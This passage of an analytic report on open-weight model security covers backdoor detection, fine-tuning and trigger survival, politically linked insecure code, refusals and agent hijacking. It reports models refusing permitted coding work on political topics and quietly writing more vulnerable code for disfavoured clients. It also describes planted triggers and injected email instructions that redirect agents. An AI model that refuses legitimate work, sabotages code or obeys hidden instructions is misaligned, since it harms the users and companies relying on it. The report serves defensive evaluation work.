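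- Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compares the activations of a 360-million-parameter model before and after fine-tuning. The best signal flagged a quarter of the triggered prompts and no others, and a quarter was the most that Kumar's cut-off allowed. Kumar used prompts already known to contain the trigger to pick out this signal, so the study shows that the trigger leaves a trace but not that someone could find it without knowing the trigger.

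Tests that compare a fine-tuned model with its base model can reveal what the fine-tuner added, but not a trigger that was already in the base model. If Alibaba or Meta had planted a trigger before release, it would be in both models, and subtracting one from the other would hide it. Activation-matched fine-tuning avoids this problem if the trusted model comes from a different developer.

| Test | Largest models tested | What the company needs | Can check a developer's own release? |
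|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 14 billion parameters | The model's files | Yes |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Mostly about 7 billion | Both models' weights and a short training run | Yes, with an independent trusted model |
| Weight comparison (Khilar) | About 0.4 billion in the main test | The base model and about five clean fine-tuned copies | No |
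| Output comparison (Sun and colleagues) | 14 billion | Output from both models and a list of tasks | No |

A company can also look for triggers while the model is running by using a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes research by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) in which probes scored above 99% at separating triggered inputs from normal ones, where guessing would score 50%. The probes had not been trained on the trigger or the harmful behaviour. However, the models came from the same line of research as *Sleeper Agents*, and a trigger designed to avoid probes might be harder to catch.

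### Why the results may not carry over to large models

The largest model in Microsoft's test had 14 billion parameters. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which Cursor built on, has about 74 times as many, and the largest Chinese open model of early 2026 has about 200 times as many.

Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no steady decline in the scanner's detection rate as model size increased within the range they tested. The scanner found four of six triggers in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and all three in a 14-billion-parameter model. This is mildly encouraging, but there are several reasons to doubt that the rates hold at much larger sizes.

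The scanner relies on the model memorising the poisoned examples it was trained on. Its makers planted their triggers in a short final round of fine-tuning, where poisoned examples made up half the data. A developer could instead spread the poisoned examples through months of training on trillions of tokens, and nobody has shown that the model would then repeat them as readily.

Tests that examine the weights have a worse record. Khilar cites work in which one such approach fell from perfect accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, where guessing would score 0.5. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, also concluded that this kind of analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

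Larger models are also harder to study. Measuring a detection rate requires planting triggers in many models and scanning all of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 models for this purpose. Doing the same with trillion-parameter models would cost far more than most research groups can spend. *ToxScreen* reports results for models of up to 70 billion parameters, but the results at that size come from trying tokens on a list that already included the trigger.

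A company running a large model can still use these scanners, but it should treat a clean result as weak evidence.

### Whether anyone has found one in a major release

No one appears to have publicly confirmed a deliberate hidden trigger in a release from a major Chinese, American or European developer. The detection studies above measured success on triggers that researchers had planted. Matsuoka's review of evidence up to August 5, 2026 found no public case of someone activating a dormant instruction in an AI agent to cause widespread damage. That finding is narrower, because a trigger could exist without anyone having used it.

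Odd behaviour linked to a topic does not prove that a model has a hidden trigger either. A model that writes weaker code when the prompt mentions a politically sensitive subject may have learned to do so in ordinary training.

The lack of confirmed cases is reassuring only to the extent that people would have noticed a hidden trigger. They probably would have noticed a crude one. If a popular model misbehaved on 0.1% of ordinary requests, it would do so 1,000 times in every million, and someone checking an agent's logs would probably notice. The weights are also public and permanent, so a developer that planted a trigger would leave evidence on thousands of other people's disks.

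The lack of reported cases is much weaker evidence against a precise trigger. Such a trigger would do nothing until someone used it, perhaps against a single target, and the victim might discover stolen credentials or a flaw in its software without ever connecting them to the model. The available scanners are also unproven on large models, where such a trigger would be most valuable. It is reasonable to think that deliberate triggers in major releases are rare, since developers have a lot to lose and nobody has found one, but they cannot be ruled out.

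### Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a trigger

Most of the evidence suggests that fine-tuning a model on a company's own clean data will not remove a hidden trigger. Safety training failed to remove one in *Sleeper Agents*. Matsuoka describes BadAgent, an experiment in which agents secretly downloaded malicious software or bought a product of the attacker's choosing. The attack generally still worked more than 90% of the time after further fine-tuning on clean data. Zhang and colleagues planted a trigger for recovering training data, and it also survived fine-tuning.

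A likely reason is that fine-tuning changes only the behaviour its examples exercise. If no example contains the trigger, the training doesn't push the model to respond to it differently.

Removing the affected part of the network is no more reliable. Hughes and colleagues removed half of certain components from their models. This lowered the success rate of triggers that switched off refusals from about 21% to between 7 and 10%, but it also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Triggers that made the model's tone negative were harder to remove. When the researchers removed 90% of the network, the model did no better than guessing on general knowledge, and the negative tone became more common. Khilar reset every weight that the detection method had examined to its original value, and the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

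Fine-tuning can itself be the trigger, as in research by Gloaguen and colleagues cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). Such a model would pass every test on arrival, then change when the company trained it on its own data, so a company that fine-tunes a model needs to test it again afterwards.

A company that finds a working trigger in a derivative model can go back to the developer's original release and repeat the fine-tuning in-house. If the trigger is in the original release, the company has no clean version to return to and should switch to a different model.

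## Insecure code, refusals and agent hijacking without a planted trigger

A model with no planted trigger can still write insecure code, refuse ordinary work, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email. Testers have found these faults in both American and Chinese models, at very different rates. Public debate is mostly about whether Chinese models are worse and, if so, whether that is deliberate.

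### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

Much of that argument comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 directly from its weights, so filters in DeepSeek's online service could not affect the results.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as database access and cryptography, and varied the standing instruction given before each task. The plain version told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a client that had no bearing on the task, such as an industrial control system based in Tibet. The researchers ran every task five times with each of the 121 versions, for a total of 250 prompts per version and 30,250 overall.

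Another language model graded the answers from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person graded 85 answers as a check, and the automatic grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

The share of vulnerable answers rose from 19% with the plain instruction to 27.2% with the Tibetan control system. CrowdStrike calls this rise of 8.2 percentage points an increase of almost 50%, which is right as a ratio but easy to misread as half of all the code being insecure. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code less secure.

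In one example, the researchers asked R1 for code to process PayPal payments. R1 wrote a secure version when they named no client. When they said the client was a financial institution based in Tibet, it put secret values directly in the code, handled user data unsafely and made basic language errors. Its reply still described the code as following PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community group with a working sign-up form and an administration panel that anyone could open without logging in. Sites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

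CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. It often showed the same bias more strongly, so an American base model can acquire this behaviour from another model's output.

The 19% baseline matters more to most companies than the Tibet figure. If a company's tasks resembled CrowdStrike's, it could expect about 190 answers in every 1,000 to contain vulnerable code with no political terms in its prompts, and mentioning Tibet in every prompt would add about 82.

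### How many answers a comparison needs

Giving R1 one task twice, once mentioning the Tibetan client and once not, shows almost nothing about whether the mention makes its code less secure. At CrowdStrike's rates, both answers or neither will be vulnerable in about 64% of such pairs. Only the answer for the Tibetan client will be vulnerable in 22%, and only the other answer in 14%.

The usual formula for the number of answers needed in each condition is:

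n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two flaw rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% in a test for a change in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 19% and 27.2%, n is about 410.

| Answers per condition | Chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% |
|---|---|
| 50 (one attempt at each of CrowdStrike's tasks) | 16% |
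| 100 | 28% |
| 250 (CrowdStrike's number) | 59% |
| 410 | 80% |
| 550 | 90% |

The formula assumes that all answers are independent, but five attempts at the same task tend to be similar. The 410 answers should therefore come from many different tasks.

CrowdStrike compared 120 modified instructions with the plain one, so about six would pass a 5% significance test by luck even if none had any effect. Taken alone, the Tibet result would pass that test, with about a 3% probability of a gap this large arising by chance. CrowdStrike describes several of its differences as statistically significant but does not publish the calculations. Several related topics pushed the rate the same way, which is better evidence than any single figure.

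### An attempt to repeat the result

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz and Aditya Singh tried to repeat CrowdStrike's study and found no noticeable effect. They tested two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five attempts at each. They also graded the answers with simple yes-or-no questions, and then used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a public test that checks code with fixed rules instead of a language model.

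This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per condition, the main test had only about a 28% chance of detecting the original difference. Even 282 per condition would have raised that chance to only about 64%. The author also warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method, and that neither of them had a security background.

More surprisingly, the grader in this version classed 85% of R1's ordinary answers as vulnerable, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's test. The tasks and grading instructions were different, and evidently these choices can matter far more than the political trigger. An 85% baseline also leaves little room for a trigger to raise the rate.

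### Booz Allen's comparison of five models

In May 2026 the defence contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American one, and published the results in *What's in America's Code?* (2026). The main finding was that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder got a 130% higher vulnerability score when told in the prompt that the code was for the US government.

The table gives the changes and refusal rates for all five models. The refusal rates come from a separate part of the study, and Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* matches them to the models. The last column applies the sample-size formula, treating each change as if it were a change from a flaw rate of 19%. Booz Allen's score is a different measure, so the column is only a rough guide.

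| Model | Score change with US government prompt | Refusals on China-related tasks | Answers needed per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% | About 50 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% | About 1,800 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% | About 27,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% | Not applicable |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% | About 1,900 |

According to Booz Allen's technical appendix, the full study had 3,389 runs, of which only 1,016 received a vulnerability score. If the scored runs were spread evenly over the five models and 27 trigger conditions, each combination would have seven or eight. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, so some comparisons may be based on more runs, but the chart doesn't show the number of runs behind each bar or a margin of error.

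The Qwen result could well be real, because a change that large shows up even in a modest sample. The changes for MiniMax and Claude are much less certain, and the study was far too small to distinguish DeepSeek's 5% from zero. The claim that "three of four Chinese models" got worse depends on counting that 5%.

Booz Allen attributes the missing scores to refusals, but a model that refuses only some tasks is still scored on the ones it completes. If the government prompt changed which tasks Qwen refused, its average score could have changed without any change in how it writes code.

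The study doesn't support a general ranking of countries either. Help Net Security points out that Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, below Claude's. Claude was the only American model tested, so the study can't show whether it is typical of American models.

It is also unclear how Booz Allen accessed the models. Its report lists both online and locally hosted access, but a representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online rather than locally. An online service can add instructions or filters that a self-hosting company would not encounter. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, told Fox News that models used online may be more prone to bias.

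Heim found the study credible overall but thought it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had deliberately planted these triggers. He expected the difference in security to be fairly small in practice. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London was more critical. He thought the prompts were unnatural because a real government employee would be unlikely to tell the model who they work for, and he saw too little evidence to generalise about Chinese models. On the prompts, Heim said an agent can get this information from the existing files it reads, since a licence notice at the top of a file can identify the agency that owns it.

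Booz Allen reports no backdoors and no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, and calls its results a snapshot from "a single experiment". It still recommends banning the Chinese models it tested from government and critical infrastructure work. Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and government technology services, and the report promotes the firm's ability to test foreign models. The four Chinese developers did not respond to Fox News, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication.

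### Political refusals

Refusals are easier to confirm than changes in code quality, because anyone can see them. In CrowdStrike's tests, R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while the Western models almost always complied.

R1 often produced a full plan for the code, then answered only that it could not help. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". The researchers ran the weights without any outside filter, so the refusal must come from R1's training, and moving the model to a company's own servers does not remove it.

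Booz Allen's refusal test used pairs of matching requests. For example, one request was for a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and the other was for a tool to detect Cozy Bear, a Russian group. A model that refuses both may be refusing government security work in general, but refusing only the request about the Chinese group suggests a political rule.

The design is sensible, but Booz Allen's account of the results contradicts itself. According to the appendix, every Chinese vendor refused the China version "in all cases", and this pattern held for "all five vendors". But only four of the vendors are Chinese, and the appendix's chart shows refusal rates from 8% for DeepSeek to 80% for MiniMax. If the chart is right, the Chinese models differ from each other more than DeepSeek differs from Claude.

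A high refusal rate on these topics doesn't mean that a model is cautious in general. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of everyday coding requests, repeated 1,126 prompts with several models and reported that Qwen refused least.

Most companies will rarely see a political refusal, though a newsroom that covers China or a software firm with customers in Taiwan might see them often. Staff lose time to these refusals, but they notice them and can switch to another model. A refusal that stops an agent halfway through an overnight job is more of a nuisance.

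A model that accepted a request and quietly did the work badly would be worse than one that refused. Booz Allen describes one possible case. When asked for missile-telemetry code, MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against military work in its reasoning, then wrote the code anyway, with references to six software packages that did not exist. Invented packages are a common fault in generated code, so this one answer doesn't show that the rule caused the errors. If Booz Allen used MiniMax's online service, the rule could have come from the service's instructions rather than the model itself.

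### Agent hijacking

Agent hijacking means getting an agent to follow instructions hidden in the material it reads. For example, an employee might ask an agent to summarise the morning's email. If one message contains an instruction to forward the latest invoices to an outside address, a hijacked agent forwards them.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, the open-weight gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave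 away login details. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the result applies to self-hosting.

All of those models are now old, and a larger study has since made the comparison between countries less clear-cut. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply.

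Every model failed at least some of the time. The success rate was 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 4.8% against Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then reran up to 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others:

| Model | Developer's country | Weights | Successful attacks in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | China | Open | 53% |
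| Nova 1 Premier | US | Closed | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | Closed | 45% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | Open | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | Closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US | Closed | 2.5% |

These rates are high because each attack had already worked on at least one model, so the models' ranking is more informative than the rates themselves. Amazon's Nova did almost as badly as Qwen, and Google cut its rate by nearly two-thirds in one model generation. Dziemian and colleagues found that open-weight models were generally less robust, and that a model's family and training mattered more than its capability. SecAlign, an open-weight model Meta trained to resist this kind of attack, was still among the weaker models.

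Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models performed best. The organisers hid the models' names from the attackers, who are therefore unlikely to have deliberately favoured any company's models.

The competition's rates probably overstate how often a single real attempt would succeed, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to provoke. But a real attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 99% at Kimi's rate and about 39% at Claude Opus 4.5's. Choosing a more robust model helps, but an agent that reads outside material also needs limits on what it can do.

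### GLM-5.2 and newer tests

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model resisted hijacking much better. CAISI again downloaded the weights and ran the model itself. In its test, HijackEval, an agent receives invented emails, calendar entries and documents, some with hidden instructions meant to provoke four malicious actions. CAISI picked the most effective of 31 public attacks for each combination of model, action and hiding place. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

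CAISI then used an automated system that develops new attacks against each model and learns from the attacks that fail. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of attack than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. Models compared in the security tests included DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and several versions of Claude Opus.

The gap between those two results shows that a perfect score on known attacks can mislead, because a developer can train a model to ignore published attacks but an attacker can write a new one. CAISI concludes only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. The adaptive test covered one malicious action and one hiding place, with five independent runs.

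CAISI tested the American models with the filters their developers run around them, and the open-weight models without filters, as a company would get them from the hub. This fairly compares what a company would be using on the first day, but it does not isolate the quality of the weights, and a self-hosting company can add its own filters.

The GLM-5.2 assessment appears to contain CAISI's latest published hijacking results for a Chinese model. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek has closed the gap found in 2025. A newer assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 covered only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

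### Harm to the company and misuse by others

Reports on a model's "security" often combine results on agent hijacking, which harms the company running the agent, with results on whether the model helps criminals write malware, which harms other people. Criminals can use the model whether or not a particular company has installed it.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only misuse. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and the model completed a simulated attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 likewise refused none of ten tasks to develop working exploits, although it refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose.

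Jailbreaks fall between the two kinds. In the 2025 evaluation, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. A bank whose analysts use the model to summarise reports has little reason to worry about this, but users of a retailer's public chatbot might get it to explain how to commit fraud and post screenshots.

| Test result | Who is mainly at risk | Importance to a self-hosting company |
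|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | The company and its customers | High if staff use the code in products |
| Political refusals | The company, through lost work | Depends on the subject |
| Agent hijacking | The company and people whose data it holds | High if the agent reads outside material and can act |
| Successful jailbreaks | Mainly other people | Higher for public chatbots |
| Help with cyberattacks | Other people | Low, unless an employee or hijacked agent misuses it |

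As CAISI notes in the GLM-5.2 assessment, anyone who self-hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards against misuse.

### Competing explanations

Different causes may lie behind different results, and several could be at work in the same model.

**Training for political conformity.** Chinese rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that training for this purpose taught R1 negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs", which then affected its coding. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow subject changes a model's behaviour on others. R1's refusals are good evidence that it had political training, but they don't prove that this training also made its code worse.

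Chinese politics alone doesn't explain one of CrowdStrike's results. According to Tom's Hardware, figures that CrowdStrike released in September 2025 showed that R1's code for the Islamic State was more flawed than its code for groups that Beijing dislikes. R1 may write worse code for any client that it has learned to treat as bad. American models could do the same for different clients.

**General quality.** Some models write less secure code than others. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, two versions of GPT-5 and a Gemini model. On ordinary prompts, DeepSeek scored lowest, writing secure code in 37 of 75 cases (49.3%). Adding requirements that set convenience against security cut its score to 1.4% and largely removed the differences between the models. These requirements were not political, and their effect was several times that of CrowdStrike's Tibet prompt.

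The wording around a task can also lead to insecure code. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) describes how a comment an attacker plants in existing code can lead a coding assistant to write vulnerable code. However, quality alone can't explain a flaw rate that changes when only the client's name changes.

**Thin safety training** is the most convincing explanation for hijacking. An agent has to learn to treat text in an email as material to read, not as an order from its user, and some developers put more work into teaching this than others. The improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-5.2's lead over other open-weight models both fit this explanation. It does little to explain why mentioning Tibet would affect the code for a payment form.

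**Intent.** The earlier experiments with planted triggers showed that a developer could train a model to write worse code for selected clients. In a policy brief, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, treats CrowdStrike's findings as part of a threat of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" (FDD, 2025). CrowdStrike itself considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code.

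Sabotage is a poor explanation for these results. An attacker couldn't tell from an eight-point rise, spread over many kinds of flaw, which systems were vulnerable or how. Such a rise also shows up in tests, as it did here. The two main studies also differ on the target. In CrowdStrike's September figures, R1 wrote its most secure code for American clients, while Booz Allen reports more flaws when Qwen wrote for the US government. These are different models from different developers, so both results could be right, but together they don't suggest a common policy of weakening American software.

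### An experiment to separate them

A better study would run several models from their weights, without online filters, and give each one the same tasks for different clients. The clients should include groups that China's government dislikes, groups that are widely hated elsewhere, US agencies and neutral organisations such as a football club. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen both used some of these client types. The study should also vary the wording in ways unrelated to the client. *The Language of Security* (2026) provides a method, which is to remove one grammatical part of a standard coding prompt at a time.

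Where possible, the researchers should add a copy of each Chinese model with the political refusals trained out. The explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Political conformity | More flaws only for subjects sensitive in China, and a smaller rise in the retrained copy |
| Aversion to the client | More flaws for any hated group, in American models too |
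| General quality | Different flaw rates between models, but little change between clients |
| Sensitivity to wording | Harmless changes move the rate as much as political ones |
| Intent | The same exploitable flaw keeps appearing for one kind of client, though the model avoids it elsewhere |

The grader should not see the client's name, because a language model that grades code may also have learned political associations. CrowdStrike does not report hiding the names from its grader. Refusals should be counted separately, and a security specialist should check a sample from every condition.

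This would be feasible. Making ten comparisons instead of one, with a strict correction for the added risk of false alarms, raises the number of answers needed per condition from about 410 to about 700. Testing five models with six kinds of client would then require about 21,000 answers, fewer than CrowdStrike collected from R1 alone.

Hijacking needs a different experiment. Researchers could train two copies of one base model in the same way, except that one is also trained to ignore instructions in emails and documents, and then test both against newly written attacks. If the extra training removed most of the gap with the closed models, thin safety training would be the likely cause of that gap.

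Even the best of these tests would leave some doubt about whether a flaw was deliberate. A repeated, well-placed flaw would justify suspicion, but it could still come from bad examples in the training data. Finding out would probably require the developer's training records or testimony from someone who worked on the model.

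## How an open-weight model differs from other open-source dependencies

An open-weight model doesn't come with the public change history that an open-source library has. A library's history lists every change with a date and an account name, so when someone finds a suspicious flaw, much of the evidence about its origin is public.

The table compares the two. A CVE number is the public identifier for one particular software flaw.

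| Question | Open-source library | Open-weight model | Easier to secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a reviewer read it? | Yes, line by line | No, the weights are only numbers | Library |
| Can someone rebuild it from source? | Often, with an identical result | Not in practice | Library |
| How do updates arrive? | Through package managers, often automatically | Only when the company fetches a new version | Model |
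| How do people number and patch flaws? | A CVE number, then a new version that may differ by a few lines | Flaws in trained behaviour rarely get a number, and a reliable fix usually means retraining | Library |
| What does it depend on? | Other packages, which it lists | An inference server to run it, plus parent models and training data that may be undocumented | Library |
| What privileges does it need? | Those of the program that loads it | None of its own | Model |
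| How easily can a company replace it? | Programmers rewrite the code that calls it | Often by changing a setting, then repeating tests and fine-tuning | Usually the model |

### Where a model is the safer dependency

A software library runs with the permissions of the program that loads it, so a malicious charting library in a shop's payment program can read card numbers. Model weights stored as plain data have no permissions and cannot open a connection, so a model can act only through software that the company connects to it.

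Companies have to update libraries often, because attackers study each published flaw and look for installations that still have it. Every update is also a chance for someone to deliver hostile code, as in the PyTorch Lightning compromise. By contrast, a company can test one version of a model for a month and then run those exact files for years, though any flaws in them will remain for just as long.

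Only the weights have these advantages. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) traced everything that 48 open-source projects typically used to build and run AI systems depend on, a total of 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. A company that only serves models needs a fraction of this software, but that fraction still needs ordinary software security, including frequent updates.

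### Reading and rebuilding

A reviewer who wants to know how a program checks passwords can find that part of the source code and read it. Publishing the code doesn't guarantee that anyone understands it, and CISA (2025) warned that organisations often lack the means to assess how their software will behave under all conditions. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that a model's weights are not linked to behaviour in the way source code is. No block of numbers in a model is responsible for writing password checks, so a reviewer has no equivalent part to read.

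A reproducible build lets anyone compile the published source and compare the result, bit for bit, with the program that the project distributes. If they match, nobody added anything between the source and the distributed program. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has reached this standard for over 96% of its packages in continuous tests.

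Very few organisations could afford to retrain a large model to check it, and the new weights would almost certainly differ from the original ones anyway. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Thousands of chips working in parallel add numbers in varying orders, and over months of training these rounding differences lead to different weights.

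Anyone with a computer could therefore expose a software developer who distributes a program that doesn't match its source. The risk of exposure is much lower for a model developer, which Zingg and colleagues see as a reason to doubt that openness alone deters cheating.

Liu and Tsai looked at 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, the compressed format that llama.cpp uses. None recorded enough about how the publisher made the files for someone else to reproduce them from the record alone. Compressing a finished model takes much less computation than training one, so outsiders ought to be able to repeat it.

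Little information turned out to be missing. For four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs, Liu and Tsai worked out how the compression software handled rounding and, in some cases, how many bits it gave each part of the model. With these settings, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on ordinary x86 processors and five of eight on Arm processors. Publishers could solve much of this problem by documenting their settings. A match would show that the publisher compressed the stated model faithfully, but not how the developer trained that model.

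### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on almost every Linux system. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to accept help. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish releases.

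Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, from February and March 2024, contained a backdoor. The hostile code was inside compressed files that looked like test data. A script that added it to the finished library was in the release archives but not in the public code repository, where reviewers would normally look. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads this library indirectly, so the backdoor let whoever held a secret key run commands without logging in.

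Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed it while measuring the speed of a database. Logins on his test machine were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He also remembered odd errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced both to the XZ library, found the script, and published his findings on March 29, 2024.

Linux distributors went back to earlier versions within days. The project's history showed which changes Jia Tan had made, so Collin and others could review them, and a clean version followed in May. Most companies had never installed the bad versions, which had mainly reached test releases of Linux.

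Suppose a small lab publishes a hypothetical coding model, Tern-30B. A trusted contributor has added 1,000 poisoned examples to its training data, so the model writes insecure login code whenever the prompt names a certain bank.

An attacker gains access the same way Jia Tan did, by earning trust, but has less need to disguise the attack. Jia Tan had to hide malicious code from anyone who might read the public repository, whereas nobody outside the lab can see Tern-30B's training data.

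Freund noticed the XZ backdoor because the extra work it made the computer do caused a delay. A trigger in a model's weights would cause no delay, because the model does the same amount of arithmetic for each token whatever values its weights have. Someone would have to notice the bad code the model wrote, and then suspect the model rather than assume it was an ordinary mistake.

Tracing the cause would also be harder. Freund traced the delay to a particular library and then to particular instructions. An investigator who suspected Tern-30B could compare its answers with and without the bank's name, or try a trigger scanner. These tests might prove that the behaviour exists, but they would not show who put it there. Zingg and colleagues note that even someone who finds poisoned examples in the training data can't easily blame the developer, who may have unknowingly collected them from a public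 website.

Going back to an earlier version works as well for weights as for code, provided that the earlier version is clean. To repair the compromised version, Collin could delete the hostile files and keep everything else, but the lab would have to find the 1,000 examples and train again without them, since further fine-tuning does not reliably remove a trigger.

Installing Tern-30B does less immediate damage than installing the backdoored version of XZ, though. The XZ backdoor could have given an attacker direct control of the machine. The flawed code that Tern-30B writes has no effect until a programmer accepts it and the company deploys it, so a code review can still catch it.

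The XZ case gives little support to the idea that many reviewers will spot a problem. The bad versions were public for about five weeks before one person found the backdoor, largely by luck. Source code and a public history, which an open-weight model lacks, were more useful afterwards, when people had to establish what had happened and what to remove.

### Log4Shell and the problem of finding every copy

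Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to write log messages. It had a feature that looked up values while writing a message and could fetch them from other computers. Anyone who could get certain text into a log, for example by typing it into a login form, could make the program download and run their code. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw privately in November 2021, and it became public the next month under the name Log4Shell.

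Companies then had to find and fix every copy of Log4j. Finding them was harder, because Log4j was often several layers down inside another product, and many companies had no list of where it was used. The fix was small. Log4j's developers published a new version, then two more within about a week as people found related problems. A company that couldn't update immediately could disable the vulnerable feature by deleting one file from the library.

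Suppose researchers announce that a short phrase makes agents running Tern-30B upload files to an outside address. The company would then have to find the original model, its own fine-tuned versions, compressed copies on employees' laptops, and products from suppliers who built on Tern-30B under another name. An AI bill of materials would help. Suppliers may increasingly have to provide one, since the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) expects voluntary guidance from CISA and its G7 partners to influence contracts and procurement questionnaires.

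Flawed models spread this way. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of them (22%) in more than 5,000 repositories. The flagged models also had 419 fine-tuned derivatives and appeared in over 1,200 running applications on Hugging Face. One model that sorts text by sentiment appeared in 449 repositories.

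Nguyen and colleagues saw no sign, in the recurring code patterns they extracted, that programs checked a model's origin before loading it. The flags concern unsafe files, network designs and operations, not what a model learned in training, and some may be false alarms. The figures show how widely a model can spread after it has been flagged, but not how many companies were harmed.

An inventory also gives a company less information about a model than about Log4j. A company could tell from a vulnerable Log4j version number that it had the flawed code. A fine-tuned copy of Tern-30B may react to the phrase strongly, weakly or not at all, so someone has to test each copy.

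There would be no equivalent of the small fix. The company could do several things instead:

- Block the phrase before it reaches the model. This takes minutes, but variations may get through, since part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate it.
- Take away the tools that make the behaviour dangerous, or limit which addresses the agent can contact. This works for any phrase, at the cost of some useful functions.
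- Switch to a different model, then repeat the testing and fine-tuning.
- Wait for a corrected Tern-30B. The company would have to test it as a new model, because retraining can change any of its behaviour.

Log4Shell and agent hijacking are similar because in both, a program treats text from a stranger as an instruction. Log4j's developers removed the lookup feature that allowed this, and Log4j could still write logs. A language model has to follow written instructions to be useful, so the company has to limit what those instructions can achieve.

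### CISA's advice to federal agencies

CISA published *Open Source Software: Security Principles and Practices* on July 30, 2026. The guide is for federal agencies, but companies in finance and health care often follow such guidance.

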